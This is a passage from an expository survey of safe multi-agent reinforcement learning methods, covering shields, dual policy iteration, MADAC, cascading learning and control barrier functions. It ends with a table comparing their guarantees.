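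An agent always has a permitted action in step 3. It can keep its current action, because the current joint action already leads to a safe state and the safe set never shrinks. This prevents one agent from leaving the others without a safe action when their turn comes.

The main theorem is that the task policies converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium. This holds for two reasons. First, when the other agents' policies are fixed, the constraint gives an agent a separate set of allowed choices in each state, so it never has to trade risk in one state for risk in another. Second, the agents share a reward, so every improvement raises the same return. Without a shared reward, a generalized equilibrium might not exist, as in the example of two robots choosing among three stations.

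The equilibrium need not be the best one for the team. Suppose two cars share a reward of 6 if both yield, 10 if only car 1 goes and 20 if only car 2 goes. If both start by yielding and car 1 is the first to update its action, it goes, and car 2 must keep yielding. The reward then stays at 10, because reaching 20 would require both cars to change at once.

The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a deterministic environment and exact calculations with a known model. Li and Azizan extend it to random environments by requiring safety with probability 1. Since the algorithm plans with the model, it doesn't need to explore. If the agents stopped after any round and used their current task policies, they would stay safe when starting from any state in the current safe set.

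### The deep-learning version

For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the tables with neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC. Each agent has one network for its task policy and another for its safety policy, and further networks estimate the return and the safety value. When actions are continuous, the agents can't list the safe ones, so MADAC uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise actions that seem to lead outside the safe set.

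Li and Azizan state that MADAC does not, in general, inherit the strict guarantees of convergence to an equilibrium from the method it approximates. It also doesn't block unsafe actions, so it lacks a shield's safety proof.

The experiments tested MADAC on three simulated walking robots, with each robot's joints divided among two to four agents. The robots had to run quickly without falling or exceeding a speed limit and, in one case, without hitting walls. Across six tasks with five training runs each, MADAC earned much more reward than the existing constrained methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It violated the constraints less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian on two of the robots and about as often on the third, HalfCheetah. On the Ant robot, it earned about as much reward as the best unconstrained method, with far fewer violations.

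MADAC still learned partly by violating safety constraints. Early in training on HalfCheetah, it often exceeded the speed limit and had more violations than MACPO. The experiments measured rewards and violations, but not how close the agents were to an equilibrium.

### Learning in order

Brorholt and colleagues use cascading learning, which keeps the shield's absolute guarantee and avoids simultaneous learning. The method requires a dependency graph, in which agent i depends on agent j if a change in j's policy alone could alter the probability of what i observes and does.

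The algorithm picks an agent that depends on no untrained agent, trains it, fixes its policy and moves on to the next. Untrained agents act at random. If every remaining agent depends on another untrained one, the dependency graph has a cycle and the algorithm stops with an error.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that an agent's observations have the same distribution during training as they will have once all agents use their final policies. They also prove that the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse. This second proof relies on each agent reaching a unique optimum. In any alternative set of policies, the first agent in the training order whose policy differs must do worse, because the agents it depends on behave as before and its original policy was the only optimal one. Without uniqueness, that agent might have an equally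 good policy that would also help an agent later in the order.

The earlier conclusion that perfectly trained cars would be in a Nash equilibrium of the shielded game holds for any acyclic dependency graph. Brorholt and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their definitions. Let agent i be the i-th agent trained, and let Jᵢ be its expected cost, which depends only on its own observations and actions. Suppose agent i switches from its trained policy πᵢ to another permitted policy πᵢ′.

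1. Agent i doesn't depend on later agents, so replacing their final policies with the random ones used in training changes neither Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) nor Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).
2. After this replacement, agent i faces exactly the environment in which it trained. Its policy πᵢ was optimal there, so πᵢ′ can't have a lower cost.
3. Therefore Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ). The same holds for every agent, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

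This argument holds even if the optima aren't unique, but each one must be a global optimum among the policies available to that agent. If training stops short of that optimum, the shortfall is the agent's best-response gap.

The policies are in equilibrium in the shielded game but probably not in the original one. As written, the cost function for the line of cars rewards a crash, because cars that collide stop with no distance between them. A car that could bypass its shield would therefore have a reason to cause a crash.

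### Staying feasible on the way to equilibrium

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory that is similar to a shield. It measures how close a system is to breaking a constraint, and a controller uses it to limit how quickly the remaining margin can shrink. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) applies this tool to static games, which have no changing environment state. Each player chooses continuous quantities, and the players share linear constraints, such as a limit on their total use of a resource.

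Each player continuously adjusts its choice to reduce its own objective function, subtracting a correction based on a multiplier for the shared constraint. Solving a small optimisation problem gives the smallest multiplier that keeps the constraint's margin from shrinking faster than a fixed rate times its current size. The players exchange information with their neighbours so that their multipliers converge to a common value.

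The earlier resource example shows how this works. Player 1 wants 1 unit, player 2 wants 1/2, and together they can use only 1. Suppose they start with nothing, share one price from the beginning and let the margin shrink at a rate of at most 2. The price is then 1/2 throughout, and the players' amounts x₁ and x₂ change according to

dx₁/dt = 2(3/4 − x₁) and dx₂/dt = 2(1/4 − x₂).

The two players' use approaches 3/4 and 1/4, the generalized equilibrium with equal multipliers. Their total use at time t is 1 − e^(−2t), which never exceeds the limit of 1. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier rises only after the players exceed the limit. If it rose at a rate equal to the excess, their total use would reach about 1.32 before settling at 1.

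Meng and colleagues prove that players who start within the constraints stay within them, and that their choices converge to the equilibrium with equal multipliers. They assume that each player's cost is convex in its own choice and that the players' combined gradients are strongly monotone, which makes this equilibrium unique. They also assume that some choice satisfies every constraint with some margin and that no constraint is redundant. They extend the method to players who know only their neighbours' decisions and to players with momentum, and test it in simulations.

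The method can't handle the crossing because the safe combinations there do not form a convex set, let alone one with linear boundaries. The proof also assumes continuous movement, but a controller that updates in discrete steps could overshoot.

### How these methods compare with shields

| Method | Games covered | Constraint | Safety during learning | Result about equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
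| Shield alone | Any finite game with a winning start | No violations | Absolute | None |
| Coordinate ascent (Alatur and colleagues) | Potential games | Limit on expected cost | Within the limit if the model is known or the safe-exploration assumptions hold | Approximate generalized Nash equilibrium |
| Independent learning (Jordan and colleagues) | Potential games with one common cost | Limit on expected cost | No guarantee | Approximate generalized Nash equilibrium at some point in training |
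| Lagrangian method (Ding and colleagues) | Two-player zero-sum games with separate states and costs | Shared limit on expected cost | Total excess grows no faster than √T | A regret bound, which does not imply convergence |
| Dual policy iteration (Li and Azizan) | Teams with a known finite model | No violations | Every planned policy is safe from its current safe set | Generalized Nash equilibrium |
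| MADAC (Li and Azizan) | Teams with continuous actions | No violations, as a training goal | No guarantee | None |
| Shields with cascading learning (Brorholt and colleagues) | Games with acyclic dependencies | No violations | Absolute | Nash equilibrium of the shielded game if every agent reaches its optimum |
| Barrier functions (Meng and colleagues) | Static games with convex costs and strongly monotone gradients | Shared linear constraints | Within the constraints throughout | Generalized Nash equilibrium with equal multipliers |
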